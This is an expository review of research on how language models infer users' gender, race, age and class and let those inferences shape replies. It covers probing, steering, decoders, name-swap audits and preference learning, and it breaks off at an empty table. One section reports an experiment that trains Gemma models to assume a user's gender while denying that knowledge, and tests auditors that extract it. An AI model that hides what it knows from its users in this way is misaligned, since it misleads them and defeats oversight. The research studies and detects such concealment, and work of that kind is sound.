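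The floor for user attributes is high because the role-playing models wrote the conversations to reflect each attribute. Counts from the user's turns alone did about as well as counts from the whole conversation. Some of the accuracy came from the role-playing model's writing style. When Garg trained the classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status.

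A network's activations can't contain more information about the user than the text they are computed from, but they can make that information easier to read. A classifier that counts words has to learn from a few thousand examples that people who mention grandchildren tend to be older, while a language model has already learned this from its training data. This advantage shows only when the classifier can't learn the same associations from its own examples, and it could learn nearly all of them from the role-played conversations.

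Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model, since a network with a detailed representation of its user's age could also produce a probe score of 98% on these conversations. Garg says a proper test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

### What a name or a job adds

A partial solution is to train a probe on one kind of wording and test it on another. Garg found this test useful for probes that detect whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons between numbers, a classifier based on wording scored 49%, about chance, on statements about Spanish translations, while the published probes reached 97%.

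Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, used a similar design to study users. They trained probes on 2,500 artificial messages that explicitly stated the user's gender, race and class, such as "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." They included the neighbour so that the probes would learn to separate the user from other people. In one test message, a user who is six months pregnant says that a poor Black man gave her his seat. A probe that reacted only to the word "man" would get her gender wrong, but the probes remained accurate on messages like this.

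The researchers then applied the same probes to messages that mentioned only a name or a job, in four open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. The first names were the 50 most common male and 50 most common female names in US census records. In Magistral, the largest model, the probe scored a randomly chosen female name as more female than a randomly chosen male name about 99% of the time. The equivalent figure for surnames most common among Black or White Americans was 98%.

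Jobs produced a similar pattern. Across 50 occupations, the gender reading correlated with the actual share of women in the job, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87 in the three larger models. The class reading followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.70. The readings also resembled people's stereotypes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took pairs of items, such as foods and sports, that American survey respondents had placed at clearly different points on a scale of gender, race or class. GPT-OSS ordered about 80% of the pairs the same way as the respondents for gender and race, and 68% for class.

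A classifier that counts words could hardly do this, because messages like "I'm a woman" contain no information about the name Connor or the job of plumber. The models must have supplied that knowledge, probably from their training text. OLMo, the smallest of the four, has a public training corpus. OLMo's gender reading for a job correlated at 0.80 with the share of women among the people the corpus describes doing that job.

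These readings do not yet show that the network has a model of the user. The user is the only person in the test messages, so if the word "nurse" shifts the activations in a female direction wherever it appears, the probe would classify the user as female even if the network represented nothing about the user in particular. The checks with neighbours and strangers make this less likely, but they used stated attributes and family roles rather than jobs and names. A message such as "my brother works with a nurse" would be a more direct test.

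### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Garg's comparison with a floor tests what a probe can read, not whether the network uses the information. A direction may shape the replies even if the probe that found it scores no higher than the floor, and later layers may ignore a direction found by a probe that scores far above it. The dispute over accuracy therefore doesn't undermine the evidence from the steering results in the dashboard study.

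Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also steered their models. They asked the models whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the user's name was Luna or Max, and whether the user lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx. As they added more of the race direction, the answers moved steadily from one country to the other. The gender and class directions had similar effects on the other two questions. They chose these stereotyped questions to make any effect easy to see.

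Steering of this kind shows that the output responds to the direction, but not that the network relies on the same direction in an ordinary chat. Adding a strong "female" signal may work much like adding the word "woman" to the text, and a competent model would respond to that word even if it never inferred anyone's gender by itself.

Causal mediation analysis tries to fill this gap by tracing the whole chain from the user's text to the reply. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up to the dashboard study, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) first measured how user attributes in the input changed the probes' readings, then studied the effects of changes inside the model. If the text changes the reading and the reading changes the reply, at least part of the text's influence on the reply probably passes through the reading. The researchers report that the user model played a causal role in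 every language model they tested. They call the analysis "delicate" because replies contain only subtle signs of how a chatbot is treating its user, and other differences between conversations can produce the same signs.

A weak steering effect is also inconclusive, because the researcher may have steered in the wrong direction. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore trained one representation for both reading and steering. Their method gives a conversation to one copy of a model, and a matrix A compresses that copy's activations into 128 numbers, v = Ah. A second copy of the model gets only a multiple-choice question about the user, for example about gender or education. A second matrix B adds Bv to this copy's activations, so the 128 numbers are its only information about the conversation. Training adjusts A and B until the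 second copy's answers match the ones the model gives when it can read the conversation.

To steer the model, the researchers computed the difference between two averages of v, such as the average for users the model took to be men and the average for users it took to be women, and then added that difference through B. In Llama 3.1 8B, this switched 78% of the model's answers to the chosen target, compared with 21% for the same procedure on the raw activations and 13% for a random change of the same size. The margin was smaller in Qwen3 8B, where a random change switched 27% of answers and the trained method switched about twice as many.

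The steering was not very precise. In Llama, it also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve attributes. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a lower estimate of a user's age should probably change the estimate of their education too. But anyone who used steering to correct one assumption would often change others.

The 78% also counts answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so it measures changes in what the model answers when asked. For ordinary replies, Holmov and colleagues give examples, such as a story whose main character changes. They also found that changing the intent the model attributed to a user could change whether it refused the same harmful request. This is stronger evidence that the model uses its user model, because refusing a request is not a guess about the user.

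Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on stated attributes can read what a model infers from ordinary text. They modeled these probes on earlier work on stereotyped introductions. In Llama, the probes scored 0.99 (macro F1) on new messages with explicit cues, but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the correct label was the model's own multiple-choice guess. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 there and 0.72 on the explicit messages. A probe's score on messages like "I'm a woman" is therefore a poor guide to how well it will read a real chat. The network may represent inferred attributes differently from stated ones, or many of the multiple-choice guesses on natural conversations may have been forced, with little underlying inference for a probe to detect.

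A probe can predict accurately even when steering along its direction has little effect. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports an example involving models' own preferences, rather than their inferences about users. In a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, the probe's predictions reached a correlation of 0.95, but steering along its direction moved the model's choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The Qwen steering test was a pilot with ten pairs of options, and stronger steering didn't help. Qwen sends each token through only some parts of the network, and steering along a single direction tends to work less well in models of that type.

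### Judging the belief by the reply

The methods so far define the right answer in two ways. One is the user's actual or assigned attribute, which the model may have got wrong. The other is what the model answers when someone asks it about the user, and many models avoid that question. GPT-5, for example, declined more than 98% of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". When a stored note mentioned the user's sport instead, it gave advice, and a sport associated with men made it favour the job stereotyped as male 83% of the time. The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the 62.5% it gives for sports associated with women refers to male or female jobs, but on either reading the sport shifted the advice by at least 20 points. (Some of the effect could come from the sport itself. A boxer might suit a physical job whatever their gender.)

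In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the AI research organisation Transluce define what a model believes about its user by what its replies assume. They take a conversation x and add a follow-up request zᵢ whose answer depends on an attribute of the user, such as a question about where to renew a driving licence. The model M writes a reply, yᵢ = M([x; zᵢ]), and an LLM judge decides which value of the attribute the reply assumes, if any. A reply that sends the user to an office in Tokyo assumes that the user lives in Japan. They combine the judgments over several replies to get the revealed belief. A tool for reading the model should recover this belief even when it is wrong about the user.

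To train such a tool, Choi and colleagues built a large set of artificial examples covering 80 attributes. Each example paired an instruction that revealed something about the user, such as how often they exercise, with a question whose answer should depend on it, such as how many calories to eat. Llama wrote two replies to each example, and GPT-4.1 mini judged what the replies assumed about the user. The researchers kept an example only if the judge rated the intended value of the attribute most likely, and rated it more likely than when Llama saw the question alone.

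The comparison with the question alone removes the effect of the model's prior. Llama tends to answer as if users are American, so a reply that suits an American doesn't show that the model used the instruction. The filter kept about 79,000 of 399,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and about 110,000 of 422,000 for the 70B version.

The tool, which Choi and colleagues call a decoder, is a second copy of Llama with light extra training. It receives the first copy's activations in place of a row of question marks, followed by a question in plain English, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user. It learned to answer from the filtered examples. During training, the activations came only from the user's question, because the instruction stated the attribute, and the decoder could have learned to copy it from there.

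Unlike a probe, a single decoder can answer questions about attributes that were not in its training set. To test this, the researchers kept six attributes out of training, including gender, age group and religious affiliation. On most of the tests, decoders not trained on those attributes did about as well as asking Llama an open question, or better.

### Gender in real conversations

The most realistic test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, with survey answers about the people. To get the model's revealed belief about the user's gender, Choi and colleagues added two requests to each conversation. One asked for a hypothetical but realistic Wikipedia infobox about the user, and the other asked for an obituary. They kept a conversation only if both replies indicated the same gender, whether or not it was correct.

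For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the revealed belief 73% of the time. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on the users' actual genders, even though only the probe had trained on PRISM conversations. However, the probe saw the activations of only five tokens, which slightly favours the decoder.

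The decoder's 61% accuracy at identifying people's actual gender is not much better than chance, and far below the 90% that GPT-4 reached on labelled Twitter accounts. Those two tests used different texts and very different models, so the gap is weak evidence about decoders. It matters more that the decoder matched the model's own assumption about gender more often (73%) than it matched the truth. One would expect this from a tool that reads the model, whereas a decoder that was simply good at spotting gender should have done best against the truth.

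The 73% applies only to conversations where the model's assumption was stable across two requests. It also depends on those requests not biasing the answer, and unbiased requests were hard to find. When the researchers asked Llama to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female, so the reply reflected the request rather than the conversation before it. Choi and colleagues found only heavily biased requests for the other attributes, and for every attribute in the 70B model. On real conversations, the comparison with revealed belief therefore rests on one attribute in one small model.

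For the 70B model, Choi and colleagues had to use the survey answers as the target. The decoder got 47% of genders right, while asking directly got 26% with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. The low scores for direct questions probably reflect refusals more than wrong guesses, and Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models improve. But the decoder's 47% is no better than a coin toss between men and women. Without a revealed belief to compare it with, we can't tell whether the decoder misread the model or correctly read a model that was often wrong.

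### Changing the decoder's answer

Unlike a simple probe, a decoder is a capable language model, so it might recover what the user wrote from the activations and then make its own guess about the user. Because the decoder started as a copy of the model under study, its guess would often match that model's assumption, even if it hadn't extracted the assumption from the activations.

In one of their tests of control, Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, for instance "male" instead of "female", and then put the altered activations back into the original model. When the decoder read every layer, the original model's output usually changed to the new value too. The model's behaviour changed much less when the decoder read only a middle layer, even though the decoder's answer had changed. The two designs were about equally good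 at reading attributes, so a test of reading alone would have missed this difference.

In a separate test, the researchers altered the model and checked whether the decoder's answers changed too. They traced which neurons (individual units in the network) most influenced Llama when it assigned a user to a country, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then strengthened one country's set while Llama processed a description of a user from another country, such as someone who can't start the day without kimchi stew. As they strengthened the French neurons, Llama became more likely to write "France" in the user's information box. The decoder's answers followed reasonably closely, although it had not been trained on anything like this. The user's words stayed the same throughout, so the decoder can't have been relying on them alone.

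This is good evidence that the decoder reads something the model uses. But it comes from short, stereotyped descriptions that a language model wrote, not from the PRISM conversations, where the cues are faint.

### Models that know the user's gender and deny it

All these tests have to estimate what the model assumes about the user. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) instead set the assumption themselves. They trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The training set contained 500 first-person questions on subjects such as health guidelines, with answers that suited one gender, plus examples of the model refusing to reveal the user's gender.

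The researchers checked that the training had worked by asking the models two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The original Gemma scored around chance. The trained versions did about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the gender.

A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then acted as an auditor. It received one exchange between a user and the trained model and had to guess which gender the trained model had learned. In some trials it also received information from the trained model's activations. One method of extracting this information, the logit lens, converts the activations at a middle layer into the words they would predict if the network stopped there. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features people can interpret.

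On everyday questions, both kinds of information generally made the auditor more accurate. The same information from the original Gemma didn't help, so the signal came from what the training had added. In one example, which the researchers chose for clarity, a user asks the model to reveal the user's gender "just between us". The model replies that it has no information, but the readout from its activations points clearly to a woman. Other readouts were harder to use. One method sometimes returned words for both genders, which could mislead the auditor.

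When users asked about the secret directly, the internal readouts still helped, but less. A model can refuse such a question without using the user's gender, so the gender may not show up in the activations then. The best method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, with words like "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence, which requires no access to the model's internals. With that continuation, the auditor identified the gender more than 90% of the time.

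These models are an easier target than an ordinary chatbot in one respect. Their "knowledge" of the user is fixed in their parameters and is the same in every conversation, whereas an inferred user model has to change with each new user. Training on a narrow set of examples can also leave unusually clear traces in the activations. Cywiński and colleagues saw this in an earlier version of their study, where internal methods worked unrealistically well on another secret-keeping model, which was trained to hide a particular word. They therefore mixed at least ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data for both that model and the gender models.

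## Stereotyped cues and the answers they change

A counterfactual test needs only a model's replies, whereas reading a user model from activations requires access to the network. The tester keeps a question fixed, changes one cue about who is asking, and compares the answers. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the cue caused the difference. Social scientists have long tested employers this way by sending them matching job applications under different names.

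The OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on a real request, "suggest 5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user's stored name was Anthony and about half the time when it was Ashley.

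One pair of replies would prove little, because a chatbot's replies vary at random. Suppose both names led to education projects half the time. A quarter of all pairs would then match the stereotype, with education for Ashley and engineering for Anthony, and another quarter would reverse it. The study therefore subtracts the second rate from the first:

score = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

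If the odds are equal for both names, the score is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. With ChatGPT's observed odds, it is about 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45, assuming the judge counts every such pair as a harmful stereotype.

### Names in ChatGPT

At the time of the study by Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats, often because its memory feature had saved it. The researchers replayed the opening messages of real chats with different names stored, testing six OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview over millions of interactions. GPT-4o judged the pairs of replies without being told which name went with which reply. When the researchers did include this information, GPT-4o classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, even after they swapped the labels.

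The gender results are the most reliable, because GPT-4o's gender ratings correlated with people's at 0.86. For race, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian names compared with White ones, 0.67 for Black names and 0.34 for Hispanic names.

The "ece" request was an extreme case. Average scores for harmful gender stereotypes were below 1% in all nine subject areas. They were highest for open-ended writing, especially stories, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst. Across 100,000 chats with GPT-4o mini, the judge found no significant difference in quality by gender or race. It rated the replies to women's names as simpler in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference, but human raters agreed only weakly with its ratings of features like this.

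The researchers also compared four of the models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good replies. Across 19 types of request, scores after this stage were about a fifth of their earlier level (the fitted slope was 0.21). Before it, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" by telling Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Both earlier answers were wrong, so some of the improvement may come from better answers, which a name is less likely to change.

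Every name came with the same message, so the study couldn't detect the effects of differences in what people write about or how they write. Other researchers have used those differences as the cue.

### Tastes as a cue

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates. A simulated user opened with either a plain greeting or an introduction stating an age, gender, race or income level, such as "Hello, I am a 16-year-old". The user then asked for advice six times, each time about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. The researchers took 404 stereotyped items, such as miso soup (Asian), beer (male) and going to the mall (teenage), from social science articles and an existing bias test.

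The researchers tested three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. To find out what a model assumed about the user, they used probes and measured how likely it was to give different completions to sentences such as "I think the race of this user is". They also asked direct questions ("What is my race?") and made indirect requests, such as for a story about attending a festival "from my culture".

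When users hadn't stated an identity, stereotyped tastes shifted the probe's readings towards many groups, including women, men, teenagers, and Asian and Hispanic users. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian items, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral items. The figures for Llama were 24.6% and 0%. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked directly. But when asked for the festival story after such a conversation, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

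Stating an identity reduced the effect of stereotyped cues but did not always remove it. If a user introduced himself as a man and then talked about stereotypically female hobbies, the models could still treat him as a woman. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of such conversations. The cues had a stronger effect on Gemma. For white and non-binary users, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated one in 24% to 39%. Mentions of the stereotyped gender also rose by 8 to 26 percentage points in Gemma's answers to indirect questions.

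The changed answers are stronger evidence than the probe figures, because these probes were trained only on introductions, and probes trained on stated attributes can be poor at detecting inferred ones. Most real chats contain much weaker signals than six stereotyped items in a row.

Steering the models towards the stated identity worked well, making it the most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. The strength needed tuning because, as it increased, Gemma's replies eventually contained only the group's name. When users hadn't stated an identity, steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and the models' answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group more often.

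Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of a cue. They gave five open models pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or teenage slang, followed by a request for five films. They used the difference between a model's activations in the two conversations as the direction to remove. On the three smaller models, this often reduced the effect of the cues more than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. How well they could remove one cue's influence without disturbing another's varied by model and attribute.

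### Real conversations as a cue

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used cues from real people's conversations. The researchers added each test question to the end of each of the 8,011 conversations in PRISM, the collection with user surveys. The questions covered whether to seek medical care, legal rights, eligibility for government benefits, politically charged facts, and what starting salary to ask for. A doctor checked that the medical answers shouldn't depend on who was asking.

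The researchers counted a model as sensitive to an identity on a question if its answers differed significantly between groups. In some areas, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were sensitive to differences between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Both models more often gave older users and Black users answers that matched a conservative view, and more often gave women answers that matched a liberal view. Older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor for the same symptoms.

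These shares measure how often the researchers could detect a difference, not how large it was. With about 8,000 conversations per question, even a small shift in the probability of "yes" can be statistically significant, and about 5% of questions would show a significant difference by chance alone. For medicine and law, the researchers also chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where its answers change most easily. The salary results are easier to judge because they are in dollars. The largest average gap between ethnic or gender groups was just over $400.

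A more basic problem is that two real conversations differ in many ways besides the user's identity. One person may have discussed job hunting and the other a holiday. Kearney and colleagues controlled for broad conversation type, but they didn't analyse which features of the text caused the differences.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated the experiment with newer models, including Qwen3.6 27B, and added 26,521 conversations from a second collection. Where salary suggestions differed significantly, the gap between the furthest groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Individual conversations, however, could shift the suggestion by up to $20,000. The researchers then compared pairs of PRISM users and measured how far apart Gemma 3 12B's average salary suggestions were:

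| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

The suggested salaries for two users who share a group and a topic differ by about $1,500. A different topic adds $173 to $184 to that gap and a different group adds $3 to $14, so most of the difference comes from neither. In the second collection, which has much finer topic labels, topic was always the strongest predictor. Conversations about luxury travel raised the suggested salary, and conversations about budgets or job hunting lowered it.

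Topic can still produce differences between groups, because groups talk about different things. Younger users discussed job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary suggestions. But including topic in the statistical analysis reduced the influence of the demographic variables by only about 14%, so topic doesn't fully explain the gap.

The models may not have recognised which groups the users belonged to. Kimi K2.6, a large open model, guessed seven attributes of PRISM users and did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two, gender and English proficiency. GPT-4 did much better on Reddit profiles. But PRISM conversations average only 3.4 turns, and the researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning to reduce computing costs.

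### Different cues, opposite conclusions

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of signalling the same identity. In one of their questions, the user reports "unexplained weight loss for two days" and asks whether to see a doctor. To signal a Black user, they stored the user's name as Tyrone, rewrote the question in African American English, put a real user's earlier chat before it, or stored a note that the user was Black. They ran 14.8 million prompts through GPT-5.2 and two small open models.

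The type of cue used to signal a user's identity affected models' answers more than the identity itself. Two different cues for the same race shifted a model's answers in ways that had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the same type of cue across two races. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another. Which gender the model favoured also depended on the cue in eight of the nine. An audit that used only one cue would have found a racial gap in a different direction from the majority of cues 32% of the time.

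The results for age are also contradictory. Kearney and colleagues found that models suggested lower salaries to older users. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) asked seven models some of the same questions. When the prompt stated the user's age, the models suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users and were more likely to advise them to see a doctor.

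Stating an attribute in the user's own message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute. Real conversation histories did so in 9, and names in the operator's instructions in only 1. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat "I am 60" as a request to take age into account. Tests that state an attribute may therefore exaggerate how much models adapt in ordinary chats.

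A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model guessed the user's group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models about the user's race, the small model OLMo never inferred "Black" from African American English. Yet switching to that dialect changed OLMo's advice more than the other models' advice, so the wording itself must have had an effect. By contrast, GPT-5.2 suggested salaries about $1,240 higher when it took the user to be Black than when it took the user to be White, while the race the cue was meant to signal had little effect of its own.

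### When the answer should change

A model is sometimes right to treat users differently. Weeber and colleagues note that extreme tiredness with nausea can signal a heart attack in many women, while for most men it may not be an emergency. A model that reassured men and women alike would give the women bad advice. The law also treats groups differently, as with the compulsory military draft in the United States, which applies only to men.

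An equal-answer test would penalise a model for getting such questions right. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups the same. They propose two scores instead. The first covers questions where groups should be treated differently and measures how often the model distinguishes them correctly, so a model that always answers "no difference" scores zero. The second falls when the model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. They also separate questions of fact, such as who can claim asylum, from questions of value, such as whether employers should make extra efforts to recruit a group. The right answer to a question of value depends on a stated principle.

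The salary questions are different because they already give the job, employer, location, education and experience. The user's race or gender should not change the suggested figure, so even a small consistent gap between groups is a fault.

A third kind of assumption needs no cue. When asked to infer the user's race from a question without cues, Llama 3.1 and OLMo answered "White" almost every time, while GPT-5.2 answered "Unknown". But a model can answer "Unknown" and still give advice that suits one group best. A better check is to compare its advice without a cue to its advice with cues for different groups. In Yan and colleagues' film test, hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White never changed them significantly. The models may already have been recommending films as if to a White user, or the White hints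 may have been weaker.

Models used as judges show a similar default. According to *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), most models given no instructions about whose view to take matched White annotators more closely than Black or Asian ones. The default can persist even when a cue is present. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models that take spoken input made little use of the age and gender cues in a speaker's voice. Their answers mostly followed the preferences of the text models they were built on.

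### Are group averages sound statistics?

The argument for using group averages is that they make guesses more accurate overall. As an invented example, suppose half of the people who ask about "ece" are women, and that 60% of the women and 5% of the men mean early childhood education. A chatbot that has to pick one meaning could ignore the user's name and always suggest engineering, or it could guess the user's gender from their name and pick the more likely meaning for that gender.

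| Who is asking | Share of users | Always engineering | Guess from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who mean education | 30% | wrong | right |
| Women who mean engineering | 20% | right | wrong |
| Men who mean engineering | 47.5% | right | right |
| Men who mean education | 2.5% | wrong | wrong |
| **Right overall** | | **67.5%** | **77.5%** |

Using the name helps 30% of users and hurts 20%, a net gain of 10 points, but the errors are predictable. Every woman who is an engineer now gets the wrong projects, and she will probably get them again the next time she asks something ambiguous. She may already be tired of people making the same mistake if she works in a male-dominated field. Models also do worse on untypical preferences when they read long conversation histories.

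Ignoring the name also fails a predictable group, everyone who means education, so predictable errors alone can't decide whether the chatbot should use the name. The disagreement is partly about whether some errors are worse than others, but it also depends on the chatbot's other options. Here it could offer projects for both meanings or ask which one the user meant, and either would work for all four groups.

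Panda and colleagues report that a model guessed that the person asking their cruise question was White because White people supposedly take more cruises. They object to any demographic guess from a neutral question. If White people do take more cruises, the question is weak evidence about the user's race. But race has little bearing on what someone should know before a cruise, so even a correct guess would hardly improve the reply.

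The statistical argument also justifies much less of the observed behaviour than it may seem to. Group averages should lose nearly all their weight once the user has stated the fact in question. A man who likes clothing design is still a man, however many designers are women, so Gemma's tendency to override what users had said about themselves is statistically unsound as well as disrespectful.

A group average can also be accurate but irrelevant to the user's question. Women in the United States earn less than men on average, which might help someone forecast a particular woman's pay, but it isn't a reason for her to ask for less. The models' salary suggestions didn't consistently follow real pay gaps either. Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men, and in the later experiments an earlier chat about luxury travel raised the suggested figure.

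## Learning a traveller's flight preferences from five choices

A traveller who keeps paying extra for short flights has shown that they value them, whatever people of the same age or income usually prefer. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can learn from such choices. The task is artificial, but simple enough for a short program to calculate exactly what each choice reveals, and the researchers compare the models with that program.

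The model plays a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights, each with a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, and recommends one. The user either confirms the recommendation or names the flight they prefer, but never explains why. After each round, the researchers ask the model for recommendations on 100 new sets of three flights, without giving feedback. The models' accuracy figures come from these new sets, where random guessing would score 33%.

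### The ideal assistant

Each feature runs from 0 to 1, so a flight x is a list of four numbers. A user is a list of four hidden weights θ, each of which is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and a weight of 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. The user's utility for a flight is the sum

U(x, θ) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + θ₄x₄

and the user always picks the flight with the highest utility. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, not counting the one who is indifferent to everything.

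The program, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 users the same probability. When the user chooses a flight c, it applies Bayes's rule:

P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) × P(θ) / P(c)

These users never make mistakes, so P(c | θ) is 1 if someone with weights θ would choose c, and 0 otherwise. Each choice therefore eliminates everyone who would have chosen differently, and the probabilities of the rest grow until they add up to 1. The program then recommends the flight with the highest expected utility, which is the flight's average utility over the remaining users, weighted by their probabilities:

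EU(x) = Σ P(θ) U(x, θ)

This small example has only two features, price and duration, and four equally likely users. Maya cares only about price, so her weights are (−1, 0). Nils cares only about duration (0, −1), Olga cares equally about both (−1, −1), and Pavel cares twice as much about price as about duration (−1, −0.5). Flight A is cheap and slow (0.2, 0.9), B is expensive and fast (0.8, 0.3), and C is in between (0.5, 0.4).

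| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | A |
| Nils | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.4 | B |
| Olga | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 | C |
| Pavel | −0.65 | −0.95 | −0.7 | A |

If the user picks A, only Maya and Pavel remain, at 50% each. The next three flights are D (0.3, 0.9), E (0.4, 0.2) and F (0.9, 0.1). Maya's utilities for them are −0.3, −0.4 and −0.9, and Pavel's are −0.75, −0.5 and −0.95. The averages are −0.525, −0.45 and −0.925, so the program recommends E.

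If the user is Maya, E is the wrong recommendation, because she prefers D. But E was the safer choice, since Maya loses only 0.1 by taking E instead of D, while Pavel would lose 0.25 by taking D instead of E. Once Maya replies that she wanted D, the program can rule out Pavel.

Qiu and colleagues treat the Bayesian Assistant as an upper bound on accuracy, which is slightly too strong. The program recommends the flight with the highest expected utility, which takes into account how much a user loses from a poor recommendation, whereas accuracy depends only on whether the recommendation matches the user's choice. If people like Maya were one and a half times as common as people like Pavel, the program would still recommend E, although D would match the user's choice 60% of the time.

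The program also has details that the language models lack about how the researchers built the users, including the five possible values of each weight. The prompt describes the user to the models only as having specific preferences that stay the same. This difference may account for some of the gap between the program and the models.

### How untrained models did

| | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds |
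|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The smallest models barely beat chance and hardly improved. Llama 3 70B learned the most, but after five rounds it was only as accurate as the Bayesian Assistant had been after one. The human results in the table come from 720 participants who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. They improved more than most of the models but also fell far short of the Bayesian Assistant.

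Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to improve Gemma 2 9B's accuracy. It was 39% when they told the model to reason step by step, 36% when they replaced the flight descriptions with plain numbers, and 37% after 30 rounds instead of five.

Two further tests showed that Gemma had trouble both inferring what the user wanted and choosing a flight once it had that information. In the first, the simulated user asked Gemma to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the ratings to calculate which flight had the highest expected utility. This raised accuracy from 37% to 48%, so Gemma had learned somewhat more about the user than its recommendations reflected. In the second, the prompt included the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, but Gemma's recommendations were still right only 38% of the time.

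*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary by two of the researchers, says that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, which, before it had seen any choices, expected users to prefer cheap, short and early flights. It fits Gemma less well, because Gemma mostly expected users to have no preference, except for fewer stops. But Gemma performed worse for users whose preferences were further from its expectations.

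### Training on guesses and training on the truth

The researchers then trained the three smallest models on 6,240 example conversations, ten for each simulated user. They made two versions of the examples. In one, the assistant always recommends the flight the user goes on to choose. In the other, it recommends what the Bayesian Assistant would have recommended at that point, which is wrong about 40% of the time. Both versions include the user's actual choice after each recommendation.

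The table shows accuracy after five rounds. The models had no extra training for the hotel and shopping tasks.

| | Untrained | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
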